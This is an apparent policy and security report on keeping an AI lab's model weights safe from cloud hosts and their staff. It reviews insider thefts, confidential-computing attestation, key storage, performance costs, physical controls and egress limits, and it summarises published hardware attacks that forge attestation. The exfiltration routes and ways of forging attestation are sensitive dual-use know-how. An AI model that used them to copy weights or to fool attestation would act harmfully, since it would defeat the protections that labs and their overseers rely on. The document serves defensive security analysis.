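The closest recent case of a host's own staff attacking its tenants occurred at Opexus, a Washington company that sells record-keeping software to US government agencies. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company served more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them on servers in Ashburn, Virginia. In 2023 and 2024 it hired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers.

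Bloomberg's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that the brothers' jobs gave them access to a wide range of documents that agencies had uploaded. Opexus never obtained the security clearances that Sohaib needed for some of the work, so it kept moving him between tasks. The host's vetting had failed, but one customer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures Americans' bank deposits, insisted on its own background check before letting Sohaib access its data. The agency found the brothers' criminal records and warned Opexus's security chief.

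Opexus fired both men in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, but left Muneeb's access switched on. During the meeting, he began deleting customers' databases. The brothers deleted about 96 of them over several hours, according to the Justice Department. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant found that Muneeb also copied 1,805 files to a USB drive more than an hour after the firing. Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) cites prosecutors as saying that one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

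The brothers denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg interviewed them. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking, among other charges.

The password charge concerned a theft on 1 February, more than two weeks before the firing. Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint through a government website that Opexus maintained, and gave it to his brother. Someone then used it to get into that person's email. Mandiant's investigation, which began that month, apparently missed the theft, since it found no malicious activity by the brothers beyond the events of 18 February. Customers noticed the deletions because their systems stopped working, which doesn't happen when someone copies a password or a set of model weights.

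Opexus also told its customers in one email that there was no evidence that the two men had taken sensitive customer information. Mandiant's finding about the USB drive contradicted this, and a government agency wrote in its analysis that the contradiction raised serious concerns about the integrity of Opexus's claims. A lab that depends on its host's account of an incident could be misled in the same way, even if the host hasn't stolen anything and only wants to limit embarrassment.

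The people who hired the twins have left Opexus, and a spokesperson told CyberScoop that its standard background check now goes back ten years. The 2015 convictions were roughly eight or nine years old when Opexus hired the brothers, so the new check would have caught them by only a year or two. Opexus could have prevented most of the damage at no cost by switching off the brothers' access before the meeting in which it fired them.

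### The Google engineer who copied chip secrets

Linwei Ding stole secrets about how Google's AI data centres work while he was employed there. His case is relevant because Google is one of Anthropic's main hosts, although he stole from Google itself rather than from a tenant.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for those data centres and gave him access to confidential information about their hardware, software and AI models. According to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company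 and then founding another.

He got past two of Google's controls with very little technical skill. According to the indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google's software for detecting data theft did not detect this. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the door of a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

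Three days after Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself at an event in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up, according to Newser's *Feds*. This led its security staff to check surveillance footage, which showed the colleague with the badge on three separate days, as Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reported. They also searched his network history and found the uploads. Google's records had contained evidence of the theft for about 19 months, but nobody had recognised it.

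The badge trick is a good reason not to rely on a host's entry records alone. Those records show which card opened a door, but only the camera showed who used the card.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing. The Wire China noted that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone.

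The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is little comfort to a tenant, because the theft succeeded and Google noticed only after Ding had left. Weights would be harder to steal the way he did, because two terabytes of uploads stand out more than some PDFs. But an administrator at a host might control the system that measures uploads.

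Google could have limited the damage by letting each engineer see less. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to its work on weights, makes compartmentalisation its central principle for protecting technical secrets. A host could apply it by denying administrator access to the people who repair Claude's servers and by keeping both repair staff and administrators from working on Grok.

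### Employees recruited after they were hired

Ding passed whatever checks Google made in 2019, three years before his first upload. Saudi Arabia's recruitment of two Twitter employees was similar, except that a government was behind it from the start.

Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah could look up Twitter users' private details with their staff accounts. Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded them to look up critics of the Saudi government between November 2014 and May 2015, according to the complaint described in the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. The details included email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and IP addresses, which could help to locate the critics. Abouammo allegedly received a luxury watch and cash.

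Press reports in 2018 said that Western intelligence officials had tipped Twitter off in late 2015, months after the period covered by the complaint. When managers confronted Alzabarah, he left the United States the next day and resigned by email on the way. When prosecutors announced the charges four years later, they believed he was in Saudi Arabia. A court convicted Abouammo and initially sentenced him to 42 months in prison (Justice Department, *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*). The threat of prison deters people who expect to stay within reach of the police, but a foreign government can offer its recruits somewhere else to live.

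Twitter's users were in roughly the same position as a host's tenants, since they had entrusted their data to a company whose employees could read it. But the two men only needed to run searches in a tool their employer had already given them. Extracting weights from a well-protected server would take considerably more skill.

Some insiders are already working for someone else when they are hired. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) draws on break-ins at cloud and online software services that Mandiant, which Google owns, handled in the second half of 2025. In 7 percent of them, the attackers got in through malicious insiders. Some were North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under stolen identities, which may pass a background check. In other cases, criminals paid contractors at service providers for access to the providers' clients. The contractors handed over browser records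 containing session cookies, small files that keep a user logged in and that a thief can use to take over the login.

Those contractors are a particular concern for a lab that rents hardware. They didn't need to steal anything large, because they sold access and left the rest to the buyer. Google Cloud also says that none of the insider break-ins happened on its own infrastructure, but it has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells cloud services.

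### Microsoft's engineers in China

The newsroom ProPublica revealed in 2025 that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain sensitive cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department requires people who handle sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so the engineers worked through "digital escorts" in the United States who had security clearances. An engineer would describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system.

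This was nominally a two-person rule, but many escorts lacked the expertise to judge what they were pasting. One of them told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." A former Microsoft engineer said that an escort would have no idea if a script with a name like "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

Microsoft replied that its workers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained the escorts to protect sensitive data. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, said safeguards such as audit logs kept the remaining risk minimal. Logs help after the fact, but only if someone reads them and understands the commands, and the escorts had difficulty understanding the commands.

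Nobody has shown that anyone stole data through the escorts. The danger was that the Chinese government could have used them. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, said that any Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. An engineer in that position could be honest until the request came, so vetting would find nothing.

The Defense Department doesn't seem to have understood the arrangement. Its IT agency didn't know about the escorts until reporters called. Microsoft said it had disclosed them to the government, but ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the department and found no mention of China or foreign engineers. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had confirmed a similar arrangement had existed in its Government Community Cloud.

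The exposure lasted through three presidencies and ended because journalists reported it. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems, according to ProPublica. The department then banned its suppliers from using staff based in China. ProPublica reported that the department also required a digital record of any maintenance by the suppliers' foreign engineers.

Microsoft's management made this decision, and the Pentagon, one of the world's most powerful tenants, failed to notice it for years. A lab has much less leverage over its host than the Pentagon has over Microsoft. It should ask the host to state in writing where its remote support staff are, who employs them and which governments can give them orders.

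### Thefts that nobody has proved

All the thefts above came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen. Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Google Cloud describes a Google researcher's study of 1,002 cases of malicious insiders, drawn from public US legal documents. The insiders took data in 909 of the cases, and in 771 they did so while still employed. These figures are useful for deciding what to watch, but they omit thefts that left no court record because nobody discovered them or the company settled quietly.

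The usual methods in the study, email and USB drives, also reflect the fact that most insiders, like Ding, steal their own employer's documents. An employer knows what its engineers are supposed to be working on and has strong reason to investigate a loss, whereas a host may not know what a tenant's files contain and has some reason to hope that the tenant never hears about a theft.

There appears to be no proven public case of a cloud company's management ordering the theft of a customer's data. The nearest example may involve independent sellers on Amazon's online marketplace, who were not cloud tenants. In 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using these sellers' confidential data to guide its own competing retail business. Amazon disagreed but promised in 2022 not to use such data that way, and the Commission closed the case without a final ruling that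 Amazon had broken the law.

This absence may mean that hosts' managers do not steal from their customers. They have had nearly twenty years of opportunities, often with direct competitors as tenants. Netflix, for example, has long run on Amazon's cloud while competing with Amazon's video service. A host would lose more from being caught than it would gain from stealing, as Hodak argued about Microsoft. Over two decades, a disgruntled former employee would probably have told someone about any theft.

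A host's theft of model weights might also go undetected. Copying leaves the original files in place, the host keeps most of the records, and the managers who ordered the theft can also decide what the company investigates. A rival that used stolen weights to help train its next model could plausibly say that its own researchers had caught up.

The first reading is more likely to be right about the past. It is less reassuring about model weights, because few earlier tenants kept so much of their value in files that a competitor could use within days. Under either reading, the clean record can't justify a public claim that the weights are safe from a host's managers, which was the issue in the dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard.

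## Protecting model weights on machines the lab does not own

A lab that can't tell whether its host's managers are honest can encrypt the weights to depend less on their honesty. Encrypting disks protects the weights if a technician steals a failed drive, and encrypting connections protects them if an engineer copies traffic from a cable, but neither protects them while the model is running.

To answer a request, the chips multiply numbers that represent the user's text by the weights, layer after layer, and they need the true values of the weights. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with numbers that stay encrypted. However, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes these methods as not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI models. A server therefore holds readable weights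 in memory for as long as it serves customers, and anyone who controls the hypervisor can reach them.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent the host from reading the weights. The hardware sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, whose memory even the operating system can't read. It disables debugging tools inside the enclave and produces signed proof, called attestation, of which software is running there. The lab then relies mostly on the chip makers, rather than the host, to keep the weights from being read.

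### How it works on one rented server

The steps below apply to a server with a suitable Intel or AMD processor and a recent Nvidia GPU. Much of the detail comes from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's own description of its two most widely used generations of AI chips.

1. The chip's key: Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and neither software nor the host can ever read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The lab trusts Nvidia and its factories not to have kept copies.
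2. Measured start-up: the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it blocks changes to that firmware until the next restart. The processor starts the lab's software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts with a key the host doesn't have. The hardware also takes measurements, which are short codes calculated from the software that come out differently if anyone has changed even one character. Here the lab trusts Nvidia for the GPU, and Intel or AMD for the processor.
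3. The link between processor and GPU: Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key by a method that works even if somebody is listening. They encrypt everything they send each other from then on. The lab trusts Nvidia's driver and standard cryptography, so it needn't trust whoever could attach a probe to the circuit board.
4. The attestation report: the GPU signs a list of its measurements and settings, and the processor signs another for the virtual machine. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the GPU's list covers whether secure start-up is on, whether debugging is off, and a random number used only for this check. The random number stops a host from replaying an old report. The lab trusts the chips to describe themselves honestly.
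5. The lab's check: the lab traces the GPU's certificate back to Nvidia, asks whether Nvidia has revoked it, and compares the measurements with the expected values. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, gives this order. Intel describes a separate verifier for its processor. Nvidia supplies the expected values for its own firmware, so the lab is trusting the manufacturer to mark its own work.
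6. Release of the decryption key: if everything matches, a key service encrypts the key to the weights so that only the virtual machine that produced the report can read it. The lab trusts whoever runs the key service.
7. Loading the weights: the virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU, and passes them through memory that the host can see but can't decipher. The GPU decrypts them into its own memory. On Nvidia's H100, access controls protect that memory but the chip doesn't encrypt it, as elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, explains. From here the lab trusts the physical chip package, and its own software not to send the weights out.

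If a host installs firmware that copies memory, the measurements in the report should not match the expected values, and the lab does not send the key, so the host has only encrypted files. The GPU also blocks the management controller from accessing anything that could expose the tenant's data, so an administrator with the controller's password can see the GPU's temperature but not the model.

The host can still cut the power or the network. Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its chips should withstand, which matters because the host is a possible attacker with physical access to them. Researchers have already broken some of these protections.

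The seventh step also requires the lab to trust the program inside the enclave, which can decrypt the weights and could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both lab and host to be able to read its source code. They warn that whoever compiles the program could still add code that isn't in the source. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the program separately and checks that the results are identical.

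### Where to keep the decryption key

A lab that carries out all seven steps correctly can still expose the weights to its host by storing the key in the wrong place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to store it.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the host's own key service, which usually has built-in support for attestation. But the host runs that service and could bypass its rules to decrypt the weights. An outsider who hijacked the lab's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing one policy.

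The lab can instead run the key service on its own machine or on one rented from a different cloud company. A rogue manager at the first host would then need help from someone at the lab or the second company. But the lab has to build the service and check attestation reports itself, which is hard to do without mistakes.

The third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the keys never exist outside protected hardware. RAND effectively requires this at its security level SL4. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service loses its keys if it is switched off.

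The lab should log each release of the key, wherever it keeps the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest disconnecting the key service except when a server needs to load the weights. The lab must also withdraw permission from old versions of its enclave program. Otherwise a thief could start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation and use the flaw to get the weights out.

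Besides having the key in the right place, RAND's SL4 requires a confidential GPU to be protected against physical attacks and to run only audited, signed code in its enclave. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs lacked the physical protection. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic protects the weights only while the model is answering requests, so an attacker could still steal them from an unencrypted backup on another server.

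### How much it slows the work

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same jobs on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, found that the protection barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdown comes from communication, because each command from processor to GPU takes about 12 millionths of a second longer and traffic between GPUs must be encrypted.

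How much output is lost depends more on the software than on the chip. On one GPU, an ordinary version of a popular serving program lost 34 to 39 percent of its output because the GPU kept stopping while the CPU collected each new piece of text. After changes let the two work at the same time again, the loss usually fell below 1 percent.

Lee, Wang and colleagues had earlier found very large slowdowns when several GPUs trained a model together (*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, 2025).

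| Work | Slowdown with protection on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, ordinary software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3%, but 14% for short replies | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on newer B300 GPUs | 1–7.5% | Nvidia |
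| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on four GPUs, 2025 study | 8.7 times as long on average, at worst 41.6 times | Lee and colleagues |

Lee and colleagues sent data in larger batches, which cut their worst case, a version of the language model GPT-2, to about three times the normal training time. Asad and Grunseid trained different models and divided the work differently, so the improvement since then is real but hard to measure exactly. The recent figures come from companies that sell the technology. Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but in its own table the loss exceeds 2 percent in most tests.

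Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX roughly $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, a 3 percent slowdown would waste about $93 million of computing power a month, and a 35 percent slowdown with unadapted software would waste more than $1 billion. A lab short of computing power would notice even the smaller loss, though it is a modest price for keeping the weights from a competitor.

Protection also slows loading. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, filling one GPU's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take between 18 and 52 seconds, compared with about 4 without protection. The delay matters little for a server that then runs for weeks. Engineers also lose the detailed performance counters they use to find slow code, because an attacker could learn from them what the GPU is doing. Nvidia offers a development mode that turns the counters back on, but a lab should refuse to release its key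 to a GPU in that mode.

None of these measurements covers a large training run, which spreads its work over thousands of GPUs in many servers. Those GPUs normally send data directly to each other through the network cards. Confidential mode blocks this on current hardware, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. A standard exists that would remove this detour, but they were still waiting for hardware and drivers that support it.

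Inference is much easier to confine to one server. Eight B200s together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on one server with room left for users' conversations. Anthropic's work at SpaceX seems to be mostly inference, so on suitable chips, performance would not be a good reason to leave those weights unprotected.

### Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips

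Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the weights are only as safe as the least protected chip that holds them.

| Chip | Protection on the chip itself |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Yes, but GPUs send data to each other unencrypted |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Yes, with encrypted links among up to eight GPUs |
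| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Yes, with encrypted links across a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat |
| Google TPU | No, according to a Google representative in October 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium | None in the public documentation as of early 2026 |

The last two rows are based on elsiejang1's account of what the Google representative said at an industry workshop. The representative added that Google might plan to add the feature if demand grew. TPUs do have secure start-up, and Google's cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs that support confidential computing.

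Amazon relies on its Nitro System, which restricts staff access, and includes that restriction in its service terms. Amazon can check that approved software is running before it decrypts any weights. Nitro isolates the server around a Trainium chip, but the chip has no published equivalent of Nvidia's on-chip protection. For chips like this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the processor's enclave takes control of the AI chip and blocks all other software from accessing it. They call this "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted between the enclave and the chip.

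Attestation on TPUs or Trainium would protect Anthropic against a technician or a rogue data centre manager, but might not if the order to steal the weights came from the top of Google or Amazon. When Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, SpaceX can't forge Nvidia's signature. Google and Amazon design the chips they host, so their leaders could order the employees who hold the signing keys to forge one. An outside audit of the chip design and of how each company guards its signing keys would help.

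### Who says they use it

The three largest American labs have all expressed interest in using confidential computing to protect model weights, but none appears to have said publicly that it protects its frontier weights this way on rented machines.

In May 2024, OpenAI put confidential computing on AI chips first in a list of security measures it wanted the industry to develop. That month, Google DeepMind made TPUs with confidential computing part of the highest security level in its safety framework, but according to the representative, those TPUs still didn't exist 17 months later. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes how to build such a system but doesn't say that Anthropic had built one. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's hosts fell short of the paper's recommendations.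 *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027, which implies that neither had done so when the post was published.

The labs' silence about the technology is moderate evidence that they don't yet use it widely, because naming a feature whose design Nvidia has already published would give an attacker little help and would please many business customers. Labs may still be using it quietly, since security teams dislike describing their defences.

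Hosts have said slightly more. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, were "adopting" its confidential computing. Nvidia didn't say which sites or tenants it meant, and the sentence appears in a passage promoting Vera Rubin, whose production shipments weren't due to begin until that autumn. The announcement is not evidence that SpaceX's machines protect Claude this way. Buying the newest chips also doesn't mean switching the feature on. Nvidia had earlier listed Anthropic among the companies it expected to adopt the Rubin platform, and The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reported that OpenAI planned to use it at scale from the third quarter of 2026, but neither source shows that the labs will run it in confidential mode.

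The mixture of H100, H200 and GB200 chips in Colossus 1 is a further reason for doubt. When a model is spread over several H100s or H200s, the GPUs send intermediate results to each other unencrypted. The GB200 combines newer GPUs with Nvidia's own Grace processor, but Nvidia's white paper says confidential mode on these generations needs an Intel or AMD processor. So Anthropic might not be able to get complete protection there even if SpaceX cooperates fully. An auditor should ask for a recent attestation report from each type of server that holds Claude's weights. If Anthropic can't produce one, the auditor should assume that the host can read the weights.

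### Halls, racks and people on site

When the chips can't prevent the host from accessing the model weights, a lab has to rely on physical locks and people watching the machines. These measures also help when the chips can prevent access, because they make it harder to physically attack the hardware unnoticed.

A single-tenant hall contains only one customer's machines. This keeps other customers' technicians away and makes strangers easier to spot, since the only reason to be there is to work on the lab's servers. Anthropic shares Colossus II with SpaceX, so it would need a separate hall there with its own door for this protection.

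Within the hall, the lab can lock the racks and fit numbered seals that break when someone opens a rack. A seal shows only that a rack was opened, and only if a person the lab trusts checks it. Technicians will also break seals every day for ordinary repairs, so the lab has to match each broken seal with a repair order. It should also insist that failed drives never leave the building intact.

Lab employees on site could check the seals, watch repairs and destroy the drives. Staffing one post round the clock takes about five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. A dozen such posts would cost very little compared with a rental bill of billions of dollars a month. A few dozen people can't watch hundreds of thousands of chips, so they should concentrate on the storage servers, which hold complete copies of the weights.

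Cameras let fewer people monitor a larger area, but Habryka doubted that they would prove much even if Anthropic had them. A dishonest host could mislead Anthropic about where its servers were or how much of the building the cameras covered. For example, the host could show Anthropic a well-guarded hall while some of Claude's traffic went to a server in another building.

Attestation can help with this problem, although it doesn't reveal where a chip is. Each GPU's report includes a unique identifier. Lab staff could record the identifiers as technicians install the servers, and the key service could then refuse any GPU that isn't on the list, so a server with unlisted GPUs in another building would never receive the key. To move a listed GPU there, the host would have to remove it from a rack that the lab had sealed. The cameras and the cryptography protect the weights considerably better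 together than either does alone.

All of these measures require the host's consent. If a host refuses even seals and a camera, the lab must either trust it completely or keep its best models elsewhere.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the data center. Model weights are far larger than the text a model writes, so a low limit slows a thief much more than it slows customers.

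A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives the lab most of a day to notice the transfer and stop it. At 100 gigabits a second, it takes 80 seconds, which leaves the lab hardly any time to react. A thief could halve these times by rounding each weight to half a byte, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

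The limit could be far lower for a single server. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, eight GPUs produced about 5,700 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At around four bytes a token, that is less than 0.2 megabits a second, and a thief would need more than 16 months to copy the file at that speed. But a thousand such servers together send enough legitimate text to match the size of the file in about 12 hours, so a lab that limits only the building's total traffic leaves a thief plenty of room to hide the weights among the replies.

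Training sites are harder to restrict, since the lab may regularly send backups of the partly trained weights elsewhere. The lab could keep the backups on site, or let them leave only by a separate route that a second employee has to approve.

These calculations assume that the thief has to use the limited link, but somebody at the host may have other ways out.

| Route for one terabyte | Time | Who can open it |
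|---|---|---|
| The lab's link, limited to 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours | Anyone who can use the link |
| The same link after someone raises the limit to 100 gigabits | 80 seconds | Whoever administers the router |
| The host's own maintenance network, at 10 gigabits | About 13 minutes | The host |
| A drive in a technician's pocket | A few minutes' walk | Whoever can reach the disks |

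If SpaceX administers the router at Colossus, a limit on outgoing data there depends on SpaceX keeping its promise, and an engineer could suspend it for two minutes at night. To enforce the limit itself, Anthropic would need its own router in a sealed rack where the cables leave the hall, and employees to check that no other cable leaves. It would also have to keep the keys to the disks where SpaceX can't reach them. Even without that control, the limit would help protect against outside hackers and against Anthropic's own employees, who have no other way to get a terabyte out of the building.

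## Testing whether confidential computing withstands the host

On a confidential server, the key that decrypts the weights passes through the processor's memory. Chip makers designed that memory's protection mainly to stop hostile software, such as a hijacked operating system or a hypervisor controlled by a dishonest administrator. In 2025, two academic teams tested this protection against an attacker who can also open the server. They broke it in three separate studies, using equipment that cost $1,000 or less.

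### Three attacks from 2025

The teams attacked the processors' protections. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's confidential GPUs depend on TDX or SEV-SNP in the processor beside them. All three studies used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard.

Researchers at KU Leuven and at universities in Birmingham and Lübeck built the interposer for the Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros. One of the researchers, quoted by KU Leuven, said it needs only "limited physical access" to the motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device let them corrupt or replay encrypted memory on Intel and AMD machines. *A $50 'Battering RAM' Can Bust Confidential Computing* adds that it broke AMD's attestation and that the operating system can't detect it. Intel and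 AMD's software fixes for BadRAM, the same group's 2024 attack, did not stop Battering RAM.

In the WireTap attack, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used second-hand electronics to recover the key that an Intel SGX machine uses for attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Anyone with that key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data, the researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News.

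Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory that DDR5 has replaced in most new AI servers. The WireTap team then attacked DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They built their equipment for under $1,000, and note that earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. The key let them sign attestation reports for machines that had no protection.

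The researchers got past Nvidia's protection without breaking into a GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. They then ran the work on an unprotected GPU. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides even the encrypted memory from the host's software. They did not describe forging an AMD attestation report.

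| Study | System tested | Access assumed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Forged attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | The motherboard and administrator privileges | About $50 | Access to protected memory, and the ability to alter it | Yes, on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | The opened server | Under $1,000 | The attestation key | Yes |
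| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | The opened server and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel's signing key, and other keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Yes on Intel, which also defeated Nvidia's check |

For a lab, forgery is worse than eavesdropping. A host that can forge a report doesn't have to extract the weights, because the lab's key service will send it the key to decrypt the files already on its disks. A list of approved GPUs would not prevent this by itself, since the host could take a report from a listed GPU and use it for a machine in another building.

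### Attacks published in 2026

Some newer attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, that recovers the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A host with this secret could run old, vulnerable firmware and produce an attestation report that lists the latest version. Updating the firmware doesn't restore trust in such a chip, so a lab's key service should refuse all Milan processors.

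AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also discloses a flaw that lets an attacker with physical access take control of the small security processor inside AMD's server chips. The flaw affected the Milan generation and several later ones. AMD says SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand this attack, but the company fixed the flaw anyway. It released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, roughly eight to nine months before the public notice. The notice names a platform flag for each fixed version, which an auditor can look for in attestation reports.

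Another flaw, in some of AMD's Zen 5 processors, let an administrator reroute certain data inside the machine and so interfere with a protected virtual machine. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop this kind of software attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists fixes.

The research tool TDXRay runs on the host and traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. In *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as known and out of scope for its own chips. Patterns of memory use could reveal some of what a program is doing, perhaps including users' requests. They are a poor way to steal a model's weights, because the program reads the weights in much the same pattern whatever their values.

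None of these studies read the memory of an Nvidia GPU. The most exposed part of Nvidia's hardware is probably the unencrypted link between H100s or H200s that share a model. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that the link is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it. This would hinder a hobbyist much more than a company that owns hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs and employs engineers to maintain them.

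### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results but replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the study "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this type. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 as platforms to which the researchers extended their work.

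In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix for Battering RAM because the attack lay outside its published threat model, the list of attacks a product should withstand. Four weeks later, it gave the same response to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" among Nvidia's goals, giving the example of an interposer on the processor's memory or on its link to the GPU. But they also explain that Nvidia leaves the processor's memory to Intel and AMD, which exclude that attack from their threat models. Nvidia does encrypt the link, so the goal is realistic only for an interposer on the link.

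In its current guide to running confidential software on its GPUs, Nvidia writes that confidential computing "considers most physical attacks out of scope" and that the machines should be in physically secure data centres. In the same guide, it promises "absolute IP protection from the host". In a design for AI labs that want to run their models on customers' premises, Nvidia says the lab "retains exclusive control of model weights". Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the cloud provider as untrusted, yet omits physical attacks from its list of what the design doesn't protect against. These promises make sense if "host" means the host's software and the people who log in to it, but a lab's board could easily read them as covering the company that owns the building.

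The chipmakers have a reasonable engineering reason for using weaker memory encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier confidential computing technology for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the weakness on existing processors, so the researchers expect attacks of this kind to work for the foreseeable future.

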